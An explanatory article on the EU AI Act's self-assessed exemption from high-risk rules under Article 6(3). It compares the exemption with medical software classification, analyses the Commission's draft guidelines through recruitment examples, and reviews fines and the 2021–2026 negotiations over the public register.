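# Self-assessed exemptions from high-risk AI rules and what medical software regulation shows about them

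## Regulation by intended purpose and the claim that software only assists

A self-assessed exemption is a rule that lets the maker of a product decide, without prior approval, that stricter legal obligations do not apply to the product. The European Union's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence that entered into force in August 2024, contains such a rule. The Act reserves its main safety and rights requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that filter job applications, score people's credit or help officials examine asylum claims. A company that sells software for one of these purposes may still declare that its product is not high-risk. Its main ground will usually be that a person makes the decision and the software does not materially influence it, meaning that the software has no effect on the decision's substance or outcome.

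Makers of medical software have told regulators for decades that their programs only assist a clinician who remains in charge. American and European regulators have responded with different rules, and hospitals have used the resulting products on real patients. The AI Act exemption has no comparable history. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices, so authorities cannot enforce them until then.

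### How a stated purpose sets a product's duties

Under much of European product law, the maker states what a product is for, and that purpose determines its risk class. The class determines the maker's duties and who checks that the maker has met them. Public authorities do not usually approve individual products before sale.

The AI Act follows this method. *Article 3* defines the provider as the company or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work, such as an employer or a hospital. The intended purpose is the use that the provider states in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. This may differ a good deal from how the deployer's staff actually use the system.

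Medical device law also starts from intended purpose. The EU definition of a medical device, which Pharma Deutschland's *Medical Device* reproduces, covers software that the manufacturer intends for purposes such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. An app intended to record sleep for general interest can therefore stay outside the device rules, but the same app comes under them if its maker sells it to detect sleep apnoea. Guidance from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, through which national regulators coordinate their rules, also begins the description of a software product with a statement of intended use (IMDRF (2025)).

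Before selling a product, the manufacturer carries out a conformity assessment to check that it meets its legal requirements. EU law offers eight main procedures, called modules and lettered A to H, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how they differ. Under module A, the manufacturer does the whole check itself. Most of the others involve a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority, which assesses the design, the production or both. Legislators should choose the procedure in proportion to the risk, and module A suits simple products that pose little danger to the public. Once a product is on sale, national market surveillance authorities can inspect it and order the manufacturer to correct or withdraw it.

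A provider cannot avoid a risk class simply by leaving a word out of its instructions. The European Commission says in its draft that a clause excluding high-risk uses does not help a provider whose examples or marketing promote those uses. The Commission also treats a general-purpose system as intended for high-risk uses if its documents present it as broadly applicable and do not consistently rule those uses out. The draft is not binding, and a final version was planned for the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). Even on the Commission's reading, the provider makes the assessment and the authorities supervise it.

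### Two routes to high-risk status

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act because of the product it belongs to (Article 6(1)) or because of its use (Article 6(2)).

To fall under the product route, a system must meet two conditions. First, it must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act. Those laws cover lifts, toys, pressure equipment and medical devices, among other things. Second, the relevant law must require a third-party conformity assessment for the product. A component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Stated purpose therefore matters, but a component can qualify without a safety purpose. The European Commission gives the example of software that optimises combustion in a household gas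 appliance. Its purpose is to save energy, but it is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide.

Medical software falls under this route. The law firm Taylor Wessing expects most medical devices that use AI to be high-risk, because device law already requires a notified body to assess them. Certain devices in Class I, the lowest European class, may fall outside because their makers certify them alone. The AI Act relies on the classification under device law instead of assessing a medical device's risk afresh, and that classification again depends on what the manufacturer says the software is for. A manufacturer that classifies its product too low under device law may therefore also escape the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

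The route by use covers systems in Annex III, a list of eight areas which Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces in its current form:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential private and public services, including credit, public benefits and emergency calls
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
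- the administration of justice and democratic processes

Each area contains specific uses. The employment area, for example, includes software that analyses and filters job applications or evaluates candidates. The list also includes a few health uses, such as the triage of emergency patients.

The exemption in Article 6(3) applies only to the Annex III route. It departs "from paragraph 2", which makes Annex III systems high-risk, and does not affect the product route. A provider may use it if the system meets one of four conditions about its task, such as doing only preparatory work, and does not profile individuals. A triage program that is also a medical device subject to a notified body's assessment would remain high-risk whatever its provider concluded under Article 6(3). The AI Act therefore contains no exact equivalent for medical devices of the rule for recruitment software, so the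 comparison with medicine has to draw on device law, where makers have classified their own software under different wording.

Most Annex III systems would not need an outside inspection even without the exemption. Under *Article 43*, providers in seven of the eight areas assess their own high-risk systems without a notified body. Biometrics is the exception, but even there a provider may do the check itself if it has fully applied European technical standards. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research note last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems. In the internal check, the text of which is reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies its own quality management system, technical documentation and development process.

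The exemption removes the requirements against which the provider would have checked itself, including those on risk management, training data quality, record-keeping, accuracy, cybersecurity and human oversight. A recruitment company that wrongly declares its system exempt has skipped that work, and no notified body was due to examine the system and catch the mistake.

### One dose warning, three descriptions

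Suppose a hospital program compares each prescription with the patient's weight and kidney function, and shows a warning when the dose looks too high. Its maker could describe this same calculation by writing that the program informs the doctor of the usual dose range, that it recommends a lower dose, or that it stops overdoses. The third description comes close to saying that the program decides, and would be fair if the hospital's pharmacy sends back every prescription with a warning on it.

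The wording matters because regulators treat some descriptions with more concern than others. The international forum's older scheme for medical software, which the American regulator, the FDA, describes on its website, considers how serious the patient's condition is and how significant the software's information is to the decision. Its categories run from I, for the lowest impact on patients, to IV, for the highest.

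| Role of the software's information | Critical condition | Serious condition | Non-serious condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs clinical management | II | I | I |
| Drives clinical management | III | II | I |
| Treats or diagnoses | IV | III | II |

For a patient in a critical condition, the dose program could fall anywhere from category II to category IV, and the definitions do not settle which. According to the summary on the legal news site JD Supra, software "informs" when it gives clinicians information about treatment options or gathers relevant data for them, and it "drives" management when it gives enhanced support for the safe and effective use of drugs. A dose warning fits either description, so a maker could choose "informs" because that reading costs it less, without having to lie.

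### The case for lighter rules and what it assumes

The argument for treating assistive software more lightly is reasonable. If a competent person reviews a program's output, that person can catch an error before it harms anyone, so the program is less dangerous than one that acts alone. The AI Act also treats human control as relevant to risk, since the Commission must consider how autonomously a system acts and whether a human can override it when deciding whether to add a use to Annex III.

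The other half of the argument concerns the cost of compliance. Annex III describes its areas broadly, so they can include a tool that sorts incoming job applications by department, which may do nothing that could hurt an applicant. Full compliance would burden the tool's provider for little gain in safety. The European Union's amending regulation uses similar reasoning to reduce the information that exempted providers must register. Delay also harms patients, because a hospital that waits two years for a good dose checker goes without its warnings.

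The strength of the argument depends on how many of the software's errors the reviewer catches. If a program's advice is wrong in 2 cases out of 100 and the reviewer catches 95% of the wrong advice, 1 case in 1,000 still goes wrong. If the reviewer catches only half, 10 cases in 1,000 go wrong. The same software then does ten times as much harm, but an intended purpose that describes it as assistive doesn't indicate which catch rate is more realistic.

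The argument therefore assumes that the maker classifies its product correctly, that the person can review the output, and that the person does review it. One of these assumptions can hold when another fails. For example, a maker may be honest about its program, but nurses may be too busy to question the output.

The legal rules depend most directly on the assumption that products are classified correctly. Under-classification means placing a product in a lower risk class than the law requires, or outside the rules altogether. The party that writes the intended purpose also pays for compliance, so its errors are likely to be toward under-classification. This can happen without bad faith, as the dose warning shows. Market surveillance authorities can correct a mistake afterwards, but only if they learn that the product exists and have a reason to doubt the provider's account of it.

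Whether a person can review the output depends on what the software shows and on how much time and knowledge the person has. A doctor can compare a dose warning with a published maximum in a few seconds. If the limit comes from a model trained on thousands of patient records, and the screen gives no reasons, the doctor can accept or dismiss the warning but has little to examine. Article 14 of the AI Act addresses this problem, but only for high-risk systems. It requires providers to supply these systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them understand their capacities and limitations and interpret their output correctly. A provider that claims the exemption because a human reviews the output therefore has no duty under the Act to make that output reviewable, which seems to be the weakest point in the design.

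Even a person who is able to check the software's output may not do so. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice when other available evidence shows it is wrong, or to miss what the system misses. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to help overseers stay aware of this bias, particularly when the systems give people information or recommendations for their decisions, as software that a maker would call assistive does. Awareness may not be enough. *Automation bias in the AI Act* concludes that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, similarly distinguishes oversight that improves decisions from oversight that is a procedural formality (EDPS (2025)).

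Review is hardest when the software's error is a missing warning. A doctor can question the dose program's warning about a safe prescription, but when the program fails to warn about a dangerous one, the screen looks the same as it does for a correct dose. The doctor will then catch the error only by doing the check that the hospital bought the program to do.

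## The exemption in Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act

A program that assists a recruiter by ranking job applicants does not qualify for the Article 6(3) exemption, at least as the European Commission currently reads the law. The exemption depends on the task that the provider intends the software to perform, and ranking applicants is not a minor task even when the recruiter makes the final choice.

The Commission published this reading on 19 May 2026, in draft guidelines that give examples for each Annex III use. It later extended the deadline for comments from 23 June to 23 July, according to the software vendor Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). By early December 2026 it had not adopted a final version, so its reading may still change.

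The guidelines will not be binding, but the law firm Jones Day, in *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), expects them to become a benchmark for market surveillance authorities. Article 80 of the Act (reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 80*) supports this expectation, since it requires an authority that checks a provider's claim to the exemption to base its evaluation on the conditions in Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines. A provider that disagrees would have to go to court, where the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say.

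### The opening test and the four conditions

Under the general test that opens Article 6(3), a system in an Annex III use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision-making. *Recital 53 Supplementing human activity and pattern recognition* (ai-act-law.eu), one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, defines material influence for both human and automated decisions.

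The article then says when this general test applies. The provider must intend the system for at least one of these tasks:

- (a) a narrow procedural task
- (b) improving the result of a human activity that is already complete
- (c) detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- (d) a preparatory task for an assessment in an Annex III use

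A provider cannot exempt a system simply by requiring a human to take part, for example by reviewing its output. The European Commission reasons that a human reviewer cannot change the purpose for which a provider sells a system. Human oversight is also one of the duties that come with high-risk status, so it would be odd if promising oversight were enough to avoid those duties. Human involvement can still help a provider show that the task is procedural or preparatory, or that it refines finished work. The Commission wants all four conditions read narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

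Recital 53 has three examples of a narrow procedural task: turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting incoming documents into categories, and detecting duplicates among a large number of applications. The European Commission adds the example of software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for, without judging whether the applicant is suitable. Sorting stops being procedural once it involves a value judgement. Software that labels material as useful or less useful, or scores or ranks it, is likely to affect the human assessment more broadly and so falls outside condition (a). In a visa office, exempt software may convert scanned files to text, put the documents into fixed folders and mark exact duplicates, but it loses the exemption if it also hides documents, suggests next steps or assesses the applicant's credibility.

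Condition (b) requires that a person has finished an activity, that the activity has led to a result, and that the software improves that result. The recital's example is software that improves a text somebody has already drafted. According to the European Commission, the legislators deliberately wrote "improve" instead of "review", so software that checks a decision and proposes a substantially different one does not qualify. An improvement should also not change the rights or the economic position of the people affected. Software that flags contradictions in a finished report or links each conclusion to the evidence for it does qualify.

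Software can play a larger part under condition (c). The recital's example is a program that finds inconsistencies in a teacher's grading, which may lead someone to change a grade. The European Commission sets three limits. The human assessment must be complete before the software runs. The software may compare that assessment with earlier ones, but it may not extract criteria from the earlier decisions and propose a new assessment. A person must review any discrepancy meaningfully and comprehensively, going back to the material behind the first assessment, so the software has to provide information about the discrepancy as well as flag it.

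Condition (d) covers preparatory tasks, which come before the assessment and must have a very low possible impact on it. The recital's examples include indexing, searching and linking data. The European Commission considers the task's role in the decision and how close it comes to the final human decision. For example, an exempt system may give an official who decides on public benefits the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines, because these are general information. Software that recommends an outcome or evaluates the particular case is no longer doing preparatory work.

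### The profiling override

A system that meets one of the conditions is still high-risk if it profiles people. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law. The European Commission divides that definition into three elements: the processing is automated, it uses personal data, and its purpose is to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as work performance, health, reliability or behaviour. AI systems always meet the first element, so disputes will concern the other two. Sorting people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve prediction or judgement. Customs software that assesses a shipment from its container number, route and payment method does not profile people, because it evaluates goods.

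A system can lose the exemption by profiling someone other than the person the decision affects. The Commission describes a system that compares current hiring decisions with a company's earlier ones, which could meet condition (c). If the system also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who hold the interviews, it profiles them and loses the exemption. A similar audit of past decisions qualifies for the exemption if it uses anonymised data.

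The law firm Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) says that software for recruitment, credit assessment, migration and law enforcement usually involves some profiling. The firm warns that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect. If the firm is right, the profiling override rules out the exemption for many commercially important systems, and the four conditions matter mostly for software that handles documents, appointments or past decisions.

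### A recruitment tool in four steps

Suppose a company sells a recruitment tool that handles CVs in four steps. The tool converts each CV into fields such as employer, dates and degree. It removes duplicate applications, marks each remaining CV as more or less useful for the vacancy, and ranks the candidates. Annex III covers software that analyses and filters job applications, so the tool is high-risk unless the exemption applies.

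| Step | Does a condition fit? | Is it profiling? |
|---|---|---|
| Convert CVs into fields | Yes, (a) or (d) | Not if the fields only record facts |
| Remove duplicates | Probably (a) | No |
| Mark CVs as more or less useful | No | Very likely |
| Rank candidates | No | Very likely |

The conversion closely matches the recital's example of turning unstructured data into structured data. The European Commission also exempts software that organises CV information in a database for recruiters to search, although its draft calls this a narrow procedural task but cites the condition for preparatory tasks. Software may convert file formats and sort degrees into standard categories as long as it attaches no evaluative weight to them. Conditions (b) and (c) do not apply, because no recruiter has yet produced a result to improve or an assessment to compare with earlier ones.

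Profiling could end the exemption as early as this first step. Copying "sales manager, 2019 to 2023" into a field records a fact, but software that estimates the applicant's leadership ability from the wording of the CV, or predicts how soon the applicant would leave, is evaluating a person. A provider could add either feature in a routine update, and the tool would then be high-risk even if it had no ranking function.

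The recital's example is software that detects duplicates, not software that removes them. In the visa case, the European Commission allows software to mark exact duplicates provided it does not filter out or hide documents. A recruitment tool that deletes suspected duplicates goes further. If it merges the applications of two people with the same name, one of them is excluded without anyone having read their CV. A cautious provider would have the tool flag possible duplicates and leave any deletion to a recruiter.

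The exemption fails at the third step. Marking a CV as more or less useful is almost exactly the Commission's example of a value judgement, which rules out condition (a). The mark also evaluates a particular application, so the step is not preparatory under condition (d). Conditions (b) and (c) again fail because no human assessment exists yet. Even if one condition were met, the tool would be using personal data to judge whether someone suits a job, which is very likely profiling.

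The provider could keep a more limited version of this step. The Commission accepts software that detects incomplete forms so that an office can return them to the applicant. The step could therefore be procedural if the software marked applications for a missing page, but not if it marked them for too little experience.

For the same reasons, a tool that ranks candidates does not qualify for the exemption, even if recruiters are free to ignore the ranking. In one of the European Commission's examples, a matching tool produces lists such as the top five candidates, which recruiters can review or override. The Commission classifies the tool as high-risk because its rankings and scores are a primary input to the decision. In another example, a background-check system labels some applicants "high risk", and a caseworker formally reviews the files. The Commission concludes that the output materially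 influences who advances, because the employer may exclude those applicants before the caseworker opens a file.

The provider might try to keep the exemption for the first two steps by selling them as separate modules. The Commission would assess the combined configuration as one system if the joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. It applies the same principle to agentic systems, in which several AI components interact through linked steps. A procedural module keeps the exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not contribute to outputs that materially influence the individual case. The same CV converter can therefore be exempt when recruiters search its database but lose the exemption when it passes data to a ranking module. The draft is less clear about a converter that one company sells alone and an employer later connects to another company's ranking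 software.

### Why small tools need a way out

Annex III is broad enough to include software that hardly anyone would call dangerous. The European Commission's list of exempt tools includes a scheduler that finds interview times, allows for time zones and records a candidate's request for a sign language interpreter. Other tools on the list send personalised emails confirming that an application has arrived, or check a lawyer's membership number against the bar association's register. A program that only tells a manager when a fixed-term contract is about to end can also be exempt.

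Without Article 6(3), a small company might drop its interview scheduler rather than meet the high-risk requirements, and employers would then have to arrange interviews by email. Authorities would also have to supervise schedulers along with the systems that decide who gets an interview. The four general conditions cover tools that nobody had thought of in 2024, while a list of harmless tools written into the Act would quickly become outdated. Providers can also apply the conditions without waiting for approval.

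These arguments support an exemption for schedulers and file converters, and the Commission's draft mostly limits the exemption to such tools. The arguments give little support for exempting software whose output a recruiter uses to choose between people.

### Preparation and influence

By definition, an exempt system has no impact on the substance of a decision. Few preparatory tasks would pass that test if an authority applied it literally, because people prepare material to make the later decision easier or better. Recital 53 softens the test by accepting preparatory work whose possible impact is very low. But that is a matter of degree, and the provider is the first to judge whether the impact of its system is low enough.

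Two of the European Commission's recruitment examples are hard to tell apart in practice. The searchable CV database is exempt. A sourcing tool is high-risk if it searches CV databases and websites for profiles that match a recruiter's criteria, such as years of experience, and returns a shortlist. In both cases, a recruiter enters the job's requirements and sees only some of the candidates. The Commission may see the database as only retrieving stored facts, but many search functions sort results by relevance, and a recruiter who gets 400 results may read only the first 30. A provider and an authority could therefore honestly disagree about whether such a database is preparatory or a ranking system.

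Mistakes in preparatory work can also affect who gets a job, even when the software does not evaluate anyone. Suppose the CV converter misreads employment dates in 2% of cases. Among 1,000 applicants, 20 would have the wrong amount of experience on record, and some of them would not appear when a recruiter searched for people with at least five years' experience.

The Commission's test depends on the kind of output the software is meant to produce, not on how often that output is wrong or how much recruiters rely on it. This is practical because a provider has to classify its product before sale, when it may know little about how employers will use it. But it also means the exemption can cover software that considerably affects decisions.

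### Risk that remains after a condition is met

Article 6(3) does not make clear whether meeting one of its conditions is enough to exempt a system. The provider may also have to show that the system poses no significant risk, because the article opens with that test. Recital 53 allows this stricter reading, since it states only that systems without material influence "could include" those that meet a condition.

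The European Commission takes the first view. It treats the conditions as exhaustive and any one of them as sufficient. It requires no separate assessment of risk and accepts that some risks might remain. This also works against providers, because a company cannot argue that its ranking tool is exempt because tests show it to be safe.

The drawback is that a provider may know of a risk and still claim the exemption. The bar membership check returns either "confirmed" or "not confirmed", and staff are supposed to follow up any problem by hand. A lawyer who registered under a previous surname could come back as "not confirmed", and she could lose the job if nobody in a busy personnel office follows it up. The provider has no duty under the high-risk rules to measure how often this happens or to warn the employer about it.

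The Commission does not fully follow its own position that assessing risk is not a separate step. It also wants the conditions interpreted in light of the opening test, under which the system should not materially influence the outcome. In its chapter on recruitment, it tells providers of certain tools, such as those that help write job descriptions, to examine the potential impact on people's careers and the risk of discrimination when they consider the exemption. For example, software that writes a job description from qualifications chosen by a recruiter is exempt, but software that chooses the qualifications itself is high-risk, because they affect who can get the job. This distinction is sensible, but it depends on an assessment of risk.

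An example from education is harder to defend. During an online test, a supervisor suspects a student of cheating and asks an AI system to confirm or deny this. The system, trained on data about known cheating, analyses the student's keystrokes and mouse movements and reports that the behaviour is consistent with cheating. The supervisor may then start a formal investigation. The European Commission would exempt this system under condition (b) because, in its view, the system improves the result of a completed human activity.

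That conclusion fits badly with the rest of the draft. The supervisor has a suspicion but hasn't reached a finding, so it is doubtful that any activity is complete. The report evaluates one student's case and could affect that student's legal position. It also uses personal data to evaluate a named person's behaviour, which looks like profiling, and profiling rules out the exemption altogether. A supervisor who already suspects cheating is also badly placed to question a report that supports the suspicion. If the example stays in the final guidelines, a provider of cheating-detection software could cite it to an authority under Article 80.

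Under the Act, the Commission can also modify the conditions or add new ones by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

### The provider's file and registration

A provider that relies on the exemption must document its assessment before it places the system on the market or puts it into service. According to the European Commission, the file should describe:

- the system's intended purpose
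- why the system falls within an Annex III use
- which condition or conditions apply, and why
- why the system does not perform profiling

None of these items is a measurement, so the CV converter's provider can complete the file without stating how often the software misreads a date or whether recruiters check the fields against the original CV. A market surveillance authority may request the file at any time, but it would find the provider's argument for the exemption and not necessarily evidence of how the product works in use.

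The provider must also register the exempt system in an EU database. The amending regulation of July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shortened the required entry but did not change the exemption or the duty to document it. The European Commission encourages deployers to check the database before they buy a system. Osborne Clarke argues that customers will not buy a system if they disagree with the provider's classification. That may be true of a large bank with a legal department, but a small employer is more likely to accept what the seller says.

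Responsibility can also move to the customer. If an employer changes the intended purpose of an exempt CV database to scoring candidates, the employer may take on a provider's obligations for the resulting high-risk system.

A provider avoids even this light paperwork if it concludes that its product is outside Annex III. The European Commission places software that checks job advertisements for discriminatory wording outside the list, whereas it treats a generator of job descriptions as listed but exempt. The same software package could include both products, but only the generator needs an assessment file and a register entry. A provider in a doubtful case therefore has some reason to argue that its product is not on the list.

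### Article 80 and the fines

Under Article 80, a market surveillance authority must evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to believe that the provider has wrongly treated the system as exempt. If the authority finds that the system is high-risk, it must, without undue delay, require the provider to bring the system into compliance. It can set a deadline for corrective action, and a provider that misses the deadline faces fines and may have to withdraw the system.

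As amended in July 2026, the Act makes the AI Office, part of the European Commission, solely responsible for supervising most AI systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same provider, and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. A company that develops both a language model and a recruitment tool based on it would usually answer to the AI Office, while a start-up that builds the same tool on another company's model would answer to a national authority. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text, the AI Office can act on its own initiative or on a complaint, inspect premises and order a company to explain its system. If a national authority asks it to look into a case, the office has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers.

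Article 80 also makes a provider subject to fines under Article 99 if an authority establishes that the provider classified a system as not high-risk to circumvent the requirements. The maximum fine for breaching a provider's main obligations is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information is €7.5 million or 1%.

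The maximum fine for small and medium-sized companies is the lower of the two amounts, and the July 2026 amendments extended this treatment to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger firms. A recruitment software company with a turnover of €5 million could therefore pay at most €150,000 for breaching a provider's main obligations. The €15 million ceiling in Article 99 does not expressly cover the duties to document and register an exempt system, so national penalty rules will matter for a provider that skips those steps. The AI Office, however, can fine the companies it supervises for breaching any applicable provision of the Act, as the Future of Life Institute's text shows.

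The circumvention rule requires an authority to show why the provider chose its classification. That would be easy with an internal email in which a manager admits that the tool ranks candidates, but hard if the provider had documented a plausible but wrong argument that ranking search results is preparatory. Article 80 suggests that a provider that made an honest mistake is first ordered to comply and is fined only if it doesn't. An authority might answer that a provider that sells a high-risk system without doing the required work has already breached its obligations, whatever its motive. No court has yet ruled on the question.

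If the milder reading is correct, the provider of a borderline product has little financial reason to classify it as high-risk. Suppose full compliance costs €200,000 and a provider has a one in ten chance of facing an evaluation. If it claims the exemption in good faith and loses, it pays the €200,000 later, so its expected cost is €20,000. Rebuilding a finished product may cost more than designing it properly, and customers may leave after an adverse finding. Even if this tripled the cost of losing, the expected cost would be €60,000, still well below the €200,000 cost of complying from the start. The incentive would change only if authorities evaluated many more of these systems.

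## How the exemption and its public register were negotiated, 2021 to 2026

A market surveillance authority can evaluate an exempt system under Article 80 only if it knows the system exists. It can find out most directly from the EU database, where providers must register such systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to end this registration. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, kept it but removed two of the nine items in each entry, including the summary of the provider's reasons for claiming the exemption.

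The Commission's first draft of the Act did not include the exemption. The Council and Parliament each added one, but they disagreed about whether a provider should have to tell an authority that it was claiming the exemption before the product went on sale.

### The drafts of 2021 to 2023

The Commission presented its draft in April 2021. *Artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, 2023), a briefing for members of Parliament, calls it the first attempt at a horizontal AI law, one that covers all sectors. The draft treated every system intended for a use listed in Annex III as high-risk. A provider could argue that its product fell outside the listed use, but not that the product played too small a part in that use to matter. This left authorities with a fairly simple question, but the rule also covered tools that only sorted or filed documents.

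In December 2022 the Council proposed an exception for systems whose output was "purely accessory" to the decision or action concerned, and therefore unlikely to cause a significant risk. The Commission would have had a year from the law's entry into force to specify when an output was accessory. Providers would have applied the test themselves, without notifying an authority or the public. Much like makers of medical software, the Council inferred a low risk from the software's supporting role.

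Parliament's position of June 2023 gave authorities a larger role. A listed system would be high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm. A provider that saw no such risk had to send a reasoned notification to its national authority, or to a planned EU AI office if it intended the system for more than one country. The authority had three months to object. The provider could start selling in the meantime but risked a fine if it had misclassified the system. Officials would therefore have received every claim at about the time of sale, although a busy authority could have let the three months pass without examining it.

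In September 2023 a coalition of 118 organisations called for a return to the Commission's original rule, in a statement published by AlgorithmWatch and Amnesty International (2023), among others. They objected that companies subject to the law could "unilaterally decide whether or not it should apply to them". This description was fair to the Council's text but less fair to Parliament's, which let an authority object, although the provider still made the first decision and could act on it.

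Negotiators from the three institutions met in June, July, September and October 2023, according to the European Parliament (2023). They turned to a list of conditions, known as filters, that would take a system out of the high-risk category. Digital Watch's *EU's AI Act* reported that Parliament's legal office criticised this approach, but that the leading members of Parliament kept a revised version. By 26 October the negotiators had agreed on wording for Article 6, according to Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023).

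Press coverage described the legal office's criticism as an opinion of 13 October. When a member of the public asked for a copy, Parliament replied that its Legal Service had issued no formal opinion and that it had found one informal document (*The EU Parliament’s legal office opinion on high-risk classification ‘filters’*, 2023). The criticism shows that Parliament's lawyers had doubts, but it was not a formal finding that the exemption was unlawful.

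The political compromise of December 2023 contained the four conditions and the profiling override that are now in Article 6(3). It dropped the requirement to notify an authority and instead required providers to write down their assessment and register the system in a public database before sale. Authorities could still challenge a claim afterwards, but no official had to read it. Competitors, trade unions and journalists could also read the database entry, whereas they might not have been able to read a notification.

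### The proposal to end registration

On 19 November 2025, before any provider had needed to rely on Article 6(3), the European Commission proposed amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have deleted the duty to register exempt systems but kept the duty to document the assessment. The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical and saw no policy options that it could meaningfully compare.

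The European Commission gives its main reason in a staff document published with the proposal. It argues that registration is an unjustified burden because exempt systems do not pose a significant risk. This is partly circular, because the provider made that risk judgment and registration gives others a chance to question it.

The staff document also estimates how much companies would save:

- About 222,750 companies in the EU with ten or more employees use AI.
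- A third of them, or 74,250, also develop it.
- A tenth of those developers, or 7,425, have systems in high-risk uses.
- At most a fifth of these, or 1,485, could claim the exemption.
- Each would spend 2.5 hours on registration at €40 an hour, or €100.

The total is €148,500 a year. The Commission expected the whole proposal to save between €297 million and €433 million, so registration accounted for at most 0.05% of the savings.

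Most of the steps in the estimate are assumptions, and it could well be too low. It leaves out providers based outside the EU and companies with fewer than ten employees, which must include many AI start-ups. A company with a dozen exempt tools would also need more than 2.5 hours. But even if the true cost were ten times the estimate, it would be only about €1.5 million a year across the EU.

The estimate also omits the value of what authorities and customers learn from the register. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) similarly calls the wider package's savings estimates overly simplistic and one-sided.

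If the Commission's figure of 1,485 companies is roughly right, it also weakens the case against closer checks. That is an average of 55 companies in each of the 27 member states. An authority could read all of their entries in a few weeks and could probably have handled the notifications that Parliament wanted in 2023.

Industry had asked for relief of this general kind. In October 2025, EAIF (2025), on behalf of European AI companies, recommended removing or narrowing provisions that "add burden without safety gain" and postponing the high-risk rules by 12 to 24 months. Registration is easy to criticize on those grounds, because filling in a form doesn't make an interview scheduler safer.

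The EU's data protection authorities opposed the deletion in a joint opinion issued in January 2026 by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) supports the aim of reducing paperwork but calls the savings from this change negligible. It argues that registration lets the public see why a provider considers its system harmless, and that the risk to the provider's reputation encourages a careful assessment. Deployers can use the entry when deciding whether to buy a system and how to manage its risks. Authorities learn of the system before it goes on sale and can then request the provider's file.

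The EDPB and EDPS did not think the file was enough by itself, because providers may interpret the exemption differently or apply it wrongly. In their press release, they warned that providers would have an incentive to "unduly claim exemptions to avoid public scrutiny" (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). Nobody can test that prediction yet, but it fits the low expected fine for a wrong claim under the Act.

### What a register entry contains

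Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026 that kept registration. Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. One recital, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, describes registration as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" but calls for simpler and more proportionate requirements.

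The regulation did this by deleting points 7 and 9 of Annex VIII, Section B, which lists what a provider must enter for an exempt system. Entries for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a non-public part of the database under a separate rule in Article 49.

| Item | Public entry, 2024 text | Public entry, since July 2026 | Non-public entry, since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
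| 1. Provider's name and contact details | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Details of anyone filing for the provider | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Details of any authorised representative | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Trade name and identifying reference | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Description of the intended purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Condition or conditions relied on | Yes | Yes | No |
| 7. Short summary of the provider's grounds | Yes | No | No |
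| 8. Status, such as on sale or recalled | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 9. Member states where the system is available | Yes | No | No |

The loss of the summary matters most. The provider of a CV converter must still state which condition it relies on, such as the one for narrow procedural tasks, but it no longer has to explain publicly that the software copies dates and degrees into fixed fields and does not score anyone. A customer who noticed a score on the screen could have checked it against that explanation. The reasons now remain in the provider's file, which only authorities can demand. The data protection authorities had argued for registration largely because it made these reasons public, so the compromise met their objection only in part.

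Providers might have filled point 7 with standard phrases from the Act, in which case the public has lost little. The exemption does not yet apply, so there is no body of entries to check.

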